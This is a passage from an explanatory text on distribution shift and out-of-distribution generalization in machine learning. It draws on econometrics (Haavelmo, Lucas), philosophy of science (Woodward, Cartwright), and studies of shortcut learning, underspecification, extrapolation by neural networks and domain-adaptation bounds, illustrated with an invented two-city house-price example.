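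Haavelmo said that the throttle relation has little autonomy, a term he took from his colleague Ragnar Frisch. To define it, he considered all the structures that an economy might realistically have. The larger the share of these structures in which a relation holds, the more autonomous it is. He called a relation "confluent" if it results from combining several others. A confluent relation can't be more autonomous than the ones it combines, and it is usually less so.

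In the invented cities, price = 3 × area combines the formula price = (1.5 + L) × area with the fact that L, the land value, averages 1.5 in city A. Only the formula containing L remains correct whenever land values change. Similarly, 4.9t² combines Newton's law of gravitation with the mass and radius of the Earth.

Haavelmo acknowledged that the definition gives no practical way to measure autonomy, since someone must first decide which structures are possible and how much weight each one gets. Two systems of equations can describe the same observations equally well even though only one would still hold after a change. He thought that finding the autonomous one takes factual knowledge and fruitful hypotheses, and he called it an art. Some more recent training methods try to automate part of this work by searching for relations that stay the same across several domains.

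Haavelmo also distinguished a factor's potential influence from its factual influence. The potential influence is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed. The factual influence is how much of the variation in a particular dataset comes from that factor. A planet's mass has a large potential influence on falling rocks, but its factual influence in data from Earth is zero.

A held-out score reflects only factual influence. If a developer removes a column that never varies in her data, such as the tax rate in a single city, her score won't fall. Haavelmo described this problem in economic research, where relations in the observed data often look simpler than theory suggests, and researchers are tempted to discard the elements that could explain why those relations later break down.

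For the same reason, a long record of accurate predictions doesn't show whether a relation will hold under new conditions. The relation between a car's throttle and its speed would hold for years if the car were driven only on flat roads and never repaired.

### When people change their behaviour

Sometimes the intended use of a model is what breaks the relation. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made this argument against the large models with which economists were advising governments. Such a model has the form

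yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x contains outside influences, including government policy, ε is random noise, and θ is a set of parameters estimated from past data. To compare two policies, economists put different values of x into the model and left θ alone. But θ summarizes the decisions of consumers and firms, whose best decision depends on what they expect to happen. A new policy changes what they have reason to expect, so θ changes along with x.

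His example of consumer spending shows how this works. In a theory that Lucas takes from Milton Friedman, families spend a fixed fraction k of their permanent income, which is a long-run average of what they expect to earn. Their actual income in any year also has a temporary part. A regression of spending on actual income then gives the slope

k × V(permanent) / (V(permanent) + V(temporary))

where V is the variance of each part. Take k = 0.9, and let permanent income vary three times as much as temporary income. The slope is 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.675. An economist with this regression would expect families to spend $675 of any extra $1,000.

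Now the government announces a one-time payment of $1,000. A family that spreads the money over the future at 5% interest gains about $50 a year in permanent income and spends about $45 of it in the first year. If the government had instead promised $1,000 every year, the family would spend $900 a year. The regression predicts $675 in both cases. It was accurate for the old mixture of permanent and temporary changes, so it would also have predicted well on held-out years with that mixture.

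Lucas granted that the models forecast well, but pointed out that forecasters kept adjusting them. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated equations frequently, and shifted the intercept whenever recent errors had all gone in one direction. This is sensible if the parameters θ drift over time, but then forecasts for the next few months can be quite accurate while long-run predictions have infinite variance. He concluded that good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy.

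Held-out scores have the same limit. Lucas adds that we should expect change because the people behind the data respond to their circumstances, but his argument doesn't establish how large the change will be in a given case. He expected people to adapt slowly in most cases and allowed that some of the drift has other causes, such as new technology. An old regression might remain usable for a while after a modest change of policy.

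People can react to an announcement, which is a problem physicists don't face when they study objects such as rocks. Homeowners' adverse selection against companies that buy homes is an example.

### Between a law and a local curve

The philosopher James Woodward replaced the sharp distinction between laws and accidental regularities with degrees of invariance. On his account, a relation is invariant if it continues to hold under interventions, which are changes to the cause that do not affect the outcome by any other route. Some relations hold under only a few interventions, while others hold under many. A relation can support causal explanations without being a law, as long as it holds under at least some interventions.

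Gases provide a good range of examples. Take one mole of nitrogen in a sealed 25-litre tank. Measurements at different temperatures would show that

pressure = 0.0033 × temperature

in bar and kelvin. Heating or cooling the tank doesn't disturb this relation, but moving the gas to a tank of half the size doubles the coefficient. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, covers both tanks, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. It also covers other gases and other amounts.

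The ideal gas law fails at high pressure because it ignores the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. For one mole of nitrogen at 300 K, squeezed into 0.06 litres, it gives about 416 bar. The van der Waals equation, which corrects roughly for both effects, gives about 790 bar. This equation works over a wider range, but it needs two extra constants for each gas. Similarly, Newton's law can be used for the Moon only with the Moon's mass and radius.

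Newton's law of gravitation gets the orbit of Mercury slightly wrong, and physicists now use general relativity to calculate it. Nobody could have found this limit from the observations that first supported the law. Wigner writes that every empirical law has "the disquieting quality that one does not know its limitations". He also mentions the free-electron theory of metals, which describes many properties of metals very well even though physicists consider it false.

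A relation can hold in new places without being invariant under interventions. A falling barometer predicts storms, but moving its needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so the relation is not invariant under interventions on the needle. It still holds in a new city, because low air pressure comes before storms there too. A developer who only wants predictions needs a relation that holds under the changes between her source and her target. This is a weaker requirement than holding under every possible change, but it is specific to that pair.

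### Cartwright's objection

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that the laws of physics hold as reliably as assumed so far. She argues that they describe what happens when a few components with stable capacities are carefully arranged and shielded from everything else, an arrangement she calls a nomological machine. Laboratories contain many such machines, and the solar system is a rare natural one. She sees no good reason to assume that the laws hold outside them.

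One of her examples, borrowed from Otto Neurath, is a banknote that the wind sweeps across a square in Vienna. Physics has no model that predicts where it will land. Another objection is that Newton's formula for gravity is false for some bodies if it is read as a statement about the total force between them. Two protons, for example, repel each other electrically about 10³⁶ times as strongly as gravity attracts them, so the total force between them is nothing like the one the formula gives.

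The usual reply is that Newton's formula gives only one component of the force. Physicists add the other components, such as the electrical force or the drag of the wind, and the total determines the motion. On this view the law of gravitation is true of the banknote, and we just lack knowledge of the air around it. Engineers routinely add components in this way, often for conditions that no laboratory has reproduced, and the method works well enough to get spacecraft to their destinations.

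Cartwright can answer that a spacecraft is itself a carefully arranged and shielded system, so it provides good evidence about similar arrangements, but that extending this evidence to every banknote in every wind is a matter of faith. In 1971 the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather on the Moon, and they landed together. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because one side can say that gravity acts equally on feathers even in air, and the other that the regularity appeared once there was no air to interfere.

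The success of adding components in so many different settings favours the reply, but predicting a house price doesn't depend on who is right.

Wigner believed that the laws of physics hold everywhere but allow predictions only when someone knows all the relevant determinants. Cartwright thinks the laws may not hold everywhere, and expects predictions to succeed only in the right arrangements. A house sale is much more like the banknote than a rock in a vacuum, so both would expect the developer's predictions to fail if she had only physics to rely on. If Cartwright is right, the first premise of the argument from the same physics may also be false.

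### Why anything generalizes at all

Physical laws may determine little of a dataset, but models can still learn from it. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) considers black-and-white photographs with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness. There are 256^1,000,000 possible photographs of this kind. An arbitrary rule for the probability that each one shows a cat would need a separate number for every photograph, which is far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe (about 10⁷⁸). Yet neural networks with a few million parameters recognize cats quite well, so the rules that people want networks to learn must be a tiny and unusually simple subset of all possible rules.

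"Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?" explains the simplicity of data distributions by the physics that produces them. The paper describes a distribution by its surprisal, −ln p(x), which corresponds to energy in statistical physics. In physics, this function tends to be a polynomial of low degree, typically between 2 and 4. It is also local, because things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, and often symmetric, because the same rule applies at every place and time.

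One of their examples is a microphone that records air pressure at n successive moments. The table gives the number of parameters needed to describe the distribution under each assumption, with the numbers worked out for n = 1,000:

| Assumptions | Parameters | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 | (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 | 501,501 |
| Degree 2 and local | 2n | 2,000 |
| Degree 2, local and the same at every moment | 3 | 3 |

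They add that the world produces data in stages. A cat's genes and age shape its body, its body and posture shape the image, and so on. Each stage is fairly simple, so a network with many layers can undo the stages one at a time.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis in the same tradition, also names locality and compositionality, the building of complex things from simpler parts, as the key principles behind deep learning. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) objects that physics can't be the whole explanation, because the function to learn depends on the task as well as the input. For example, the task could be to decide whether a photograph's pixel values, read as one long number, form a prime, and the physics of light wouldn't make that easy. The paper suggests instead that local methods are good enough for the problems that mattered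 in evolution.

*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that the existence of simple functions doesn't explain how a network finds the ones that recognize dogs from pixels. Lin and colleagues had limited their claim to whether a small network can represent a function, and did not address how quickly training would find it.

### Is the regularity in the world or in the observer?

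In the online post *Why does generalization work?*, Martín Soto starts from the same physical explanation and asks why physics is like that. Part of his answer is that observers are themselves large-scale patterns, so a world without such patterns would have no observers to ask the question.

Quantities such as pressure group together huge numbers of microscopic arrangements, and he further argues that nothing in the microscopic description singles out one grouping as the right one. People track pressure because it affects them, and it affects them because their bodies depend on the same kind of grouping. A universe that looks random to us might contain other observers who see many patterns in it.

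Commenters disputed this last step. One argued that some groupings take more energy to identify than others. "Red" covers a continuous range of wavelengths, so a rough measurement is enough to identify it. A colour made of wavelengths scattered across the spectrum would require precise measurements, which take more energy. Another pointed out that algorithms can find clusters in unlabelled data, which suggests that some categories are objectively better than others. Soto replied that people had already chosen the variables in which those clusters appear. This is a fair response to the point about clusters, but it doesn't answer the point about energy, which would make some groupings easier for any observer to identify.

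Another comment concerned the philosophical problem of induction. People usually justify learning from experience by assuming that the future will resemble the past, but nobody has justified that assumption without circular reasoning. The commenter interpreted the assumption to mean that past and future evidence come from the same distribution. This is much stronger than assuming that the laws of physics stay the same, because cities A and B can share those laws even if evidence from one does not resemble evidence from the other.

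### Simple in each place, but different

The physical explanation accounts for learning within a domain. A thousand houses are enough to price homes in A because the relation there is simple, with one parameter to estimate. The relation in B is just as simple, but two relations can each be easy to learn from their own data and still differ. For example, 3 × area and 6 × area each have one parameter, and 4.9t² and 0.81t² both have degree 2.

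Lin and colleagues note that discarding some of the variables from data generated by a simple process generally makes the distribution of the rest complicated. House-price data leave out most of the variables. In the invented cities the distribution happens to stay simple, which is arguably worse for the developer, because she gets an excellent fit in A and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

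Symmetry can help a model transfer to new data when the change in conditions leaves the data distribution the same. For example, if the distribution of sounds in a library is the same at every moment, a model's three parameters estimated on Monday will still be right on Tuesday. On a busy street, the laws of acoustics are the same, but the three parameters have different values.

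## Models that agree on the test set and disagree elsewhere

A model can fail in a new place even if the relationship between features and outcomes is the same there. Suppose the training homes all had between 60 and 140 m² of floor area, and builders open a new district in city A where every home has 250 m². Land values and the price formula are the same as in the rest of A, so these homes sell for 3 × 250 = 750 on average. This is covariate shift outside the source's support, so reweighting the old sales can't help.

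The developer has fitted two models to her 1,000 sales. The first is the line price = 3 × area, which predicts 750 for a 250 m² home. The second is a decision tree, which sorts homes into groups by asking yes-or-no questions about floor area and predicts the average training price in each group. Suppose it makes 20 groups of 50 homes, each about 4 m² wide. The top group runs from 136 to 140 m² and averages about 414. The 250 m² home falls into that group, so the tree predicts 414, which is 336 too low. Smaller groups and more sales from A would raise the prediction to about 420 at most, the average price of a 140 m² home.

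The two models are almost equally accurate on held-out homes. For a 100 m² home, the line is typically off by 30 and the tree by about 30.5.

### How different models continue beyond their data

A decision tree's prediction is constant beyond its outermost split. XGBoost adds up the predictions of many trees, so its prediction is also constant beyond all their splits, while a linear model's prediction continues at the same slope.

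Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, each of which outputs zero below some threshold and rises in a straight line above it. The network's predictions therefore form a series of connected straight segments, and the last segment continues indefinitely beyond the final bend. A straight line is the right shape for city A, but its slope may be inaccurate. If the last bend is at 130 m² and the network fits the final segment to the roughly 125 homes beyond it, random variation in land values leaves the slope uncertain by about 1.25. The line through the origin is fitted to all 1,000 homes, so its slope is within about 0.02 of the true value.

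| Model | Typical error for a 100 m² home | Prediction for a 250 m² home (true average 750) |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin | 30 | 750, give or take 5 |
| ReLU network | about 30 | 750, give or take 144 |
| Decision tree | 30.5 | 414 |

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on f(x) = x² for x between −3 and 3. The ReLU, sigmoid and GELU networks all fitted the training range almost exactly but gave different predictions outside it. A ReLU network's output is made of straight pieces, so it can't follow a curve far outside the data. The curve has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so the network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. Sigmoid units level off in both directions, and the sigmoid network flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU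 common in language models, stayed closest to the curve just outside the data, but at x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

ReLU networks extrapolate well when the true function is, like them, piecewise linear. A network trained on |x| over an interval around zero learns two straight pieces that meet at zero, and both remain correct at any distance. But the training data must include every bend, so a network trained on only three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth will not reproduce the other forty-seven.

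Other networks don't extrapolate in a straight line. Rocha and colleagues restrict their account to networks that predict an unbounded number and do not rescale their internal signals. They cite experiments on eight datasets in which networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, drifted towards a constant prediction as the inputs became less like the training data. That constant was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. Such predictions are arguably more dangerous than absurd extrapolations, because they look plausible and fewer people will question them.

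### No free lunch

Could the developer have known that the line was right and the tree wrong? Take a family of possible cities in which

average price = 3 × area + c × max(0, area − 140)

For homes up to 140 m² the second term is zero, so all these cities produce the same training data. Even a million more sales in that range would not help her tell the cities apart. With c = 0, a 250 m² home costs 750 and the line is right. With c = −3, buyers pay nothing for space beyond 140 m², so the same home costs 420 and the tree is nearly right. With c = 3, it costs 1,080 and both models are wrong.

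The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, generalizes this. If every function is equally likely to have generated the data, then no learning algorithm does better than any other on average at unseen points. For example, homes of three unseen sizes might each sell for more or less than 500, which gives eight equally likely combinations. Whatever a model predicts, it gets all three right in one combination, two right in three combinations, one right in another three, and none right in the last. The average is 1.5 out of 3, the same as random guessing.

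The theorem means that any reason to prefer one continuation of a price curve has to come from outside the data. It doesn't make extrapolation hopeless, because nobody believes that all continuations are equally likely. An algorithm's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. A tree has a bias towards flat continuations and a linear model towards straight ones. Neither is better in general, so the developer would need to know something about buyers and builders to justify choosing the line.

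The theorem also applies between the training points. If nobody sold a home of 101.3 m², the training sales can't rule out a sudden dip in price at that size. But held-out homes often fall in such gaps, so a bias that is wrong there shows up in the held-out error. The true error in A is an average over sizes, weighted by how often each occurs, and 250 m² had a weight of zero. The tree could be off by 336 or by a billion at that size without changing the average. The held-out guarantee therefore covers the tree only in A as it was when the developer collected her data, and not in the new district.

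### Fifty networks with the same score

The line and the tree are clearly different models, but D'Amour and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that the same problem arises among models that a developer would regard as copies of one another. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

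In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers with the same architecture on the same ImageNet data. The networks differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of the training images. All 50 classified about 76% of ordinary test images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy was about 20% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, so the seed mattered much more after the shift. A developer who trained one network and checked its accuracy only on ordinary test images could not have known whether it was one of the better ones on pixelated images.

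A much closer fit to the training data does not guarantee better extrapolation either. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on the function sin(x² + y²), using 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, and tested them at distances from 2.2 to 4. A network built from sine waves, which suits the target, had a training loss ten to a hundred times lower than a ReLU network's. At the new distances, its error was still between 1.10 and 1.31, compared with 2.33 for the ReLU network. The true values lie between −1 and 1, so always predicting zero would never be off by more than 1. Across the seeds and starting scales they tried, the configuration that fitted best was among the worst at extrapolating.

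### Shortcuts

Sometimes researchers can identify the rule that a model learned instead of the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a toy network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but failed when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned their positions. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule like this, which works on the usual test data but fails under other conditions. Position and shape predicted the label equally well in training, so which one the network learned depended only on its inductive bias.

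*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) is the best-known medical case. The study used about 158,000 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Zech and colleagues trained neural networks on data from some of these sources, then tested them on held-out images from the same hospitals and on images from other hospitals. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from the other hospitals.

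A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without, so random guessing gets 0.5.

The training data contained a shortcut, because 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. A rule could ignore the lungs and score every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. In the combined test set, roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other images came from the NIH. Of all pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, the rule therefore ranks 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%, correctly. Another 25% are ties because both images come from the same place, and ties count half, so the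 AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, which is higher than their network's score in Indiana.

A network could also follow the rule in practice, because one trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images. The hospitals differed in their scanners, their image processing, and the small metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

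Indiana's images might just have been harder, so the researchers tested whether the pneumonia network was using the hospital as a shortcut. They drew new training sets in which the two hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, and others in which one had ten times the rate of the other. With equal rates, performance in Indiana was consistent with performance on held-out images. With a tenfold difference, the held-out score went up, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence for the shortcut, because only the link between hospital and disease had changed.

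The held-out score of 0.931 was correct for a random image from the pooled collection. When an X-ray from one of those two hospitals is ambiguous, a model should take the hospital's rate into account, just as a positive termite test means more in a city with many infested houses. But a doctor already knows which hospital she is in, so the part of the score that comes from telling the hospitals apart is useless to her.

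### A board game with the wrong board

Networks still learn rules that are just good enough for their training task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained five kinds of network on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. The networks had to predict the next move from only the list of earlier moves. Their top choice was legal in 99.2% to 99.9% of cases.

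The researchers then trained the networks further to reconstruct the board from the moves. The reconstructed boards often contained errors, but the wrong boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. A network that only has to predict legal moves does not have to distinguish between positions that allow the same ones.

This matters when the task changes. After further training to judge which player had more discs, the networks' accuracy ranged from 79% for the weakest kind to 97% for the strongest, even though their scores on legal moves were within a point of each other. This comparison is looser than the one between the 50 image classifiers, because these networks had different architectures. Practice on the game also helped every network. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reached 96% with that practice and 75% without it, so it must have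 learned a good deal about the board, though evidently not everything.

### Ten million solar systems

With data on house prices or hospitals, researchers can't be certain whether the relation between inputs and outputs has changed. With simulated physics, they know whether it has, because they write the law into the simulator.

In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, recorded positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. The transformer's R² on held-out solar systems was above 0.9999. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

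They then trained the network further to output the gravitational force on a planet. They started with our solar system and 1% of the true forces, and the predicted forces were poor. In a larger version, they trained on 9,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to look for the formula that best described the network's outputs. Symbolic regression searches through combinations of operations such as addition, inverses and sines. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance.

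As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that predicts by averaging the two most similar training cases. The same search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible for a model with the right inputs.

Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and if the predictions are bad, the formula will be bad too. The strange formulas therefore don't show that the network literally computes cosines of cosines. The experiment does show that the network could predict orbits almost perfectly without having a usable notion of force, much as Kepler could predict orbits from ellipses without knowing about gravity. It tested a new task on familiar kinds of solar systems and did not test orbits outside the training range.

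Vafa and colleagues also gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the coordinates of a planet and ten of its 450 force values, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the remaining values were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and better models have since been released, so this is weak evidence about today's language models.

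### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. Neighbouring bins start training as unrelated as any two words, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. A network can hardly compute a force that depends on distance without accurate distances, and when Liu and colleagues examined the published network, the best linear reconstruction of the coordinates had an R² of only 0.86.

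They therefore gave their own transformers plain numbers and added random noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Then they varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, its internal signals encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

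Two positions suffice because, over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. Only the acceleration remains to be worked out, and it is the force divided by the planet's mass. With a long history, the network can fit an ellipse instead and does not need the force.

A general-purpose network can learn something like Newton's law, and the earlier negative result depended on choices about format and memory. But this setting was also easier, because all the stars had the same mass and so the acceleration depended on position alone. In the original setting, the stars differed in mass by up to a factor of ten.

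Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. It may not perform well far from the star, because the planet in their training orbits stayed between 0.1 and 3.6 units away, and the network would have to extrapolate the strength of gravity beyond that range. The ellipse-fitting network made more accurate long-range predictions, so a developer selecting models by held-out error would have picked it over the one that encoded the force.

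### Simulated balls

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested a video model on inputs outside its training range. They simulated short videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling in an arc. They gave the model the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and had it generate the rest. The balls in the test videos had sizes and speeds either inside or outside the training range, but the laws of motion were the same in both cases.

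A model with 310 million parameters, trained on three million videos of a ball moving at constant speed, had an average velocity error of 0.012 for speeds inside the training range. This is nearly perfect, because measuring velocity from video itself introduces an error of 0.010. Outside the range, the error was 0.427. Scale reduced the error inside the range but had no consistent effect outside it. For a medium-sized model, the error outside the range fell from 0.433 to 0.328 and then rose to 0.358 as the training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million videos.

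This evidence is unusually clean because P(Y|X) was fixed and free of noise, and the models fitted the source data almost perfectly. They still failed at speeds absent from the training data, even though the law was simply that a moving ball keeps going. Further tests suggest that the models were imitating similar training videos. When those videos showed fast balls moving in both directions, a slow ball could reverse after the first few frames, as if the model had switched to one of them. A decision tree does much the same when it gives a 250 m² home the price of the nearest homes in its training data.

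The same models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. In another simulator, each video contained four of eight types of object, such as balls, bars and jars, which gives 70 possible combinations. Kang and colleagues held back ten combinations for testing. As the training set grew from 6 combinations and 600,000 videos to 60 combinations and 6 million videos, the share of physically implausible test videos fell from 67% to 10%. More data helped here because it included combinations similar to the test cases, whereas more videos of slow balls provide no examples of fast ones.

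Kang and colleagues trained fairly small models from scratch on simple shapes. Commercial video models are far larger and learn from huge collections of real footage. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says in passing that Google's Veo 3 can generate a basketball bouncing downstairs in a way that respects gravity and momentum, but the training footage is full of everyday scenes like this. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video models capture regularities such as objects falling downwards but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. It leaves open whether models can learn those laws from video alone.

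### Finding the formula itself

If networks fail because they extrapolate using the wrong functional form, one remedy is to search for the form directly. Rocha and colleagues ran a symbolic search on the same 1,200 points from sin(x² + y²) that their networks had failed to extrapolate from. The search returned exactly that expression, with an error at the level of the computer's rounding.

The formula also changed which new points were answerable. A sine wave repeats, so 56% of the distant test points fall on a part of the wave that the training data covered. On those points the formula was right to about sixteen decimal places. A group of six neural networks had an average error of 4.43 on the same points, but disagreed with one another by far less. The answerable points were on average farther from the training data than the others (1.16 vs. 0.82), so a detector that flags distant inputs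 would have rejected the wrong ones.

The conditions were very favourable because the data had no noise and the researchers had included sine among the operations the search could use. When they removed sine, the search returned a wrong formula, and the only sign of the error was a visibly worse fit. Rocha and colleagues note that symbolic methods still fail to recover a substantial fraction of known equations on standard benchmarks. In an earlier success with real physics, which Vafa and colleagues discuss, the designers also helped the network. It recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits after they had built his laws of motion into it.

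In city A, a symbolic search would find price = 3 × area, and the developer could use this formula to predict the prices of the 250 m² homes. Her predictions for city B would still be just as wrong as before.

### Does a model have to be exact?

In September 2026, Rocha and colleagues drew a much stronger conclusion from results like these. They proposed that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes a representation "structurally equivalent to the underlying data-generating mechanism". In their view, a model merely fitted to the data is valid only where it was fitted. They say the proposal is "not a theorem" and defend it as the best explanation of where models succeed and fail.

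Structural equivalence here means that the parts of the representation and the ways of combining them match those of the mechanism, so the two agree on every admissible input by construction. Rounding errors are allowed because they come from the number system, not the data. The output may be a probability, as long as it is calculated exactly. The requirement applies only when the model makes a prediction, so a developer may use approximate methods, including neural networks, to find the right formula.

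The account gets some specific predictions right. It explains why a ReLU network extrapolates |x| but not x². It also applies to models that are partly exact. Rocha and colleagues built networks to predict 1/r², where r is the distance from a centre, and built in the fact that the value doesn't depend on direction. This kept the error at about 0.05 at new angles. At new distances, where the networks relied on a fitted curve, the error was 4.88, twice that of an ordinary network.

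Noisy data make it less clear what counts as exact. The developer's line has the right form, but the slope she estimates might be 3.01 instead of 3. On a strict reading, her line is a fitted approximation and fails the test, as would almost every formula with a measured constant. On a lenient reading, only the form has to match. Rocha and colleagues seem to prefer the lenient reading, since they accept a sine curve with three fitted numbers. But then the model's error still grows with distance, which is their objection to neural networks. At 250 m² the line is off by 2.5, which is too little to matter when pricing a home.

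The main objection to this claim is that approximate models often transfer usefully. Newton's theory isn't structurally equivalent to general relativity, but engineers still use it to send spacecraft to other planets. Kang and colleagues' models produced plausible videos for 90% of the tests with new combinations of objects. In most of the materials tests described earlier, models made predictions with an R² above 0.95 for compounds containing an element absent from their training data. If generalizing means performing well on a different distribution, as it usually does, these cases refute the claim as stated.

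Rocha and colleagues would reply that their claim is about exact agreement, not accuracy. They say that a fitted system would refute it only by agreeing exactly with a mechanism outside its own form, even on shifts that an opponent chooses. This protects the claim but removes most of its content. A system that agreed with the mechanism on every shift an opponent could choose would count as exact, so the claim comes close to saying that only exact models are exact everywhere.

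They do offer a more useful test. If more data or larger models kept improving performance on a mechanism that the model can't represent exactly, that would cast doubt on the claim. Kang and colleagues' results with new combinations look a little like this, but the extra data also covered more combinations, and nobody knows whether the improvement would continue. For speeds outside the training range, performance did not improve steadily, which fits the claim well.

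An approximation can still be useful beyond its data if someone knows how quickly the true slope can change. Suppose the developer knows that an extra square metre adds 3 to the price at 140 m², and that this amount changes by at most 0.01 with each further square metre. A straight line with that slope, extended from 140 to 250 m², can then be wrong by at most 0.01 × 110² / 2, or about 60. She could predict an average price of 750 for the new homes, to within about 60, without knowing the exact formula. She would have to get the 0.01 limit from something other than her 1,000 sales.

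## Whether training can make a model transfer

To price the 250 m² homes, the developer needed to know how quickly the slope could change, and she could not learn this from her sales in A. Researchers have designed many training methods to make models transfer with less outside knowledge. Some use unlabelled data from the target, meaning features without outcomes. Others train on several domains, such as several cities or hospitals, to find what stays the same across them.

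### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how badly a model can do on the target. Their result concerns yes-or-no predictions. A developer chooses a rule h from some family of rules, and, leaving aside sampling error,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The source error is the familiar one, which held-out data can estimate.

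The distance d measures how much the features differ between source and target, counting only differences that matter to the family of rules. Any two rules in the family disagree on some share of source cases and some share of target cases. The largest gap between these two shares, over all pairs of rules, is ½d. This gap lies between 0 and 1 and can be estimated without outcomes. In practice, developers train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. If it does well, the distance is large.

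The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single rule in the family can achieve. Call the rule that achieves it h*. The proof has three steps:

1. On the target, h is wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree.
2. The two rules disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong.

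So the target error of h is at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

In the two-city example, suppose the developer wants to predict whether a home will sell for more than 420. Suppose also that every home sells at exactly its city's average price for its size, and that she considers only rules of the form "yes if the floor area is above some cutoff". No home in A sells for more than 420, so a cutoff of 140 m² gives a source error of zero. Floor areas have the same distribution in both cities, so d is also zero. But in B every home above 70 m² sells for more than 420, and these make up 87.5% of the homes. For each of those sizes the right answer is no in A and yes in B, so any cutoff gives the wrong answer in one of the cities, and λ is therefore 0.875. The bound on the target error is 87.5%, which is exactly the error her rule makes.

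Calculating λ requires outcomes from the target. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of these outcomes to calculate it accurately would not need to adapt a source model. In their experiments classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, they assumed that λ was negligible. This is reasonable because most words of praise mean the same for a book as for a kitchen appliance. Their estimate of the distance between product types then correlated well with the loss from training on one type and testing on another. The bound was useless as a numerical guarantee, because the distance alone was well above one half for some pairs of product types.

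Recording land values in A and B would reduce λ to zero, because the rule "(1.5 + L) × area is above 420" is right in both cities. But the two cities' land values hardly overlap, so with a reasonably flexible family of rules ½d rises to about 1 and the bound permits any error. It has to, because "always no" fits the sales in A as well as the correct rule does.

This also explains how methods that make source and target features look alike can backfire, as DANN did on the satellite images. Dropping the land-value column lowers ½d from about 1 to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 0.875, and the developer would see only the drop in ½d.

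### What no algorithm can do

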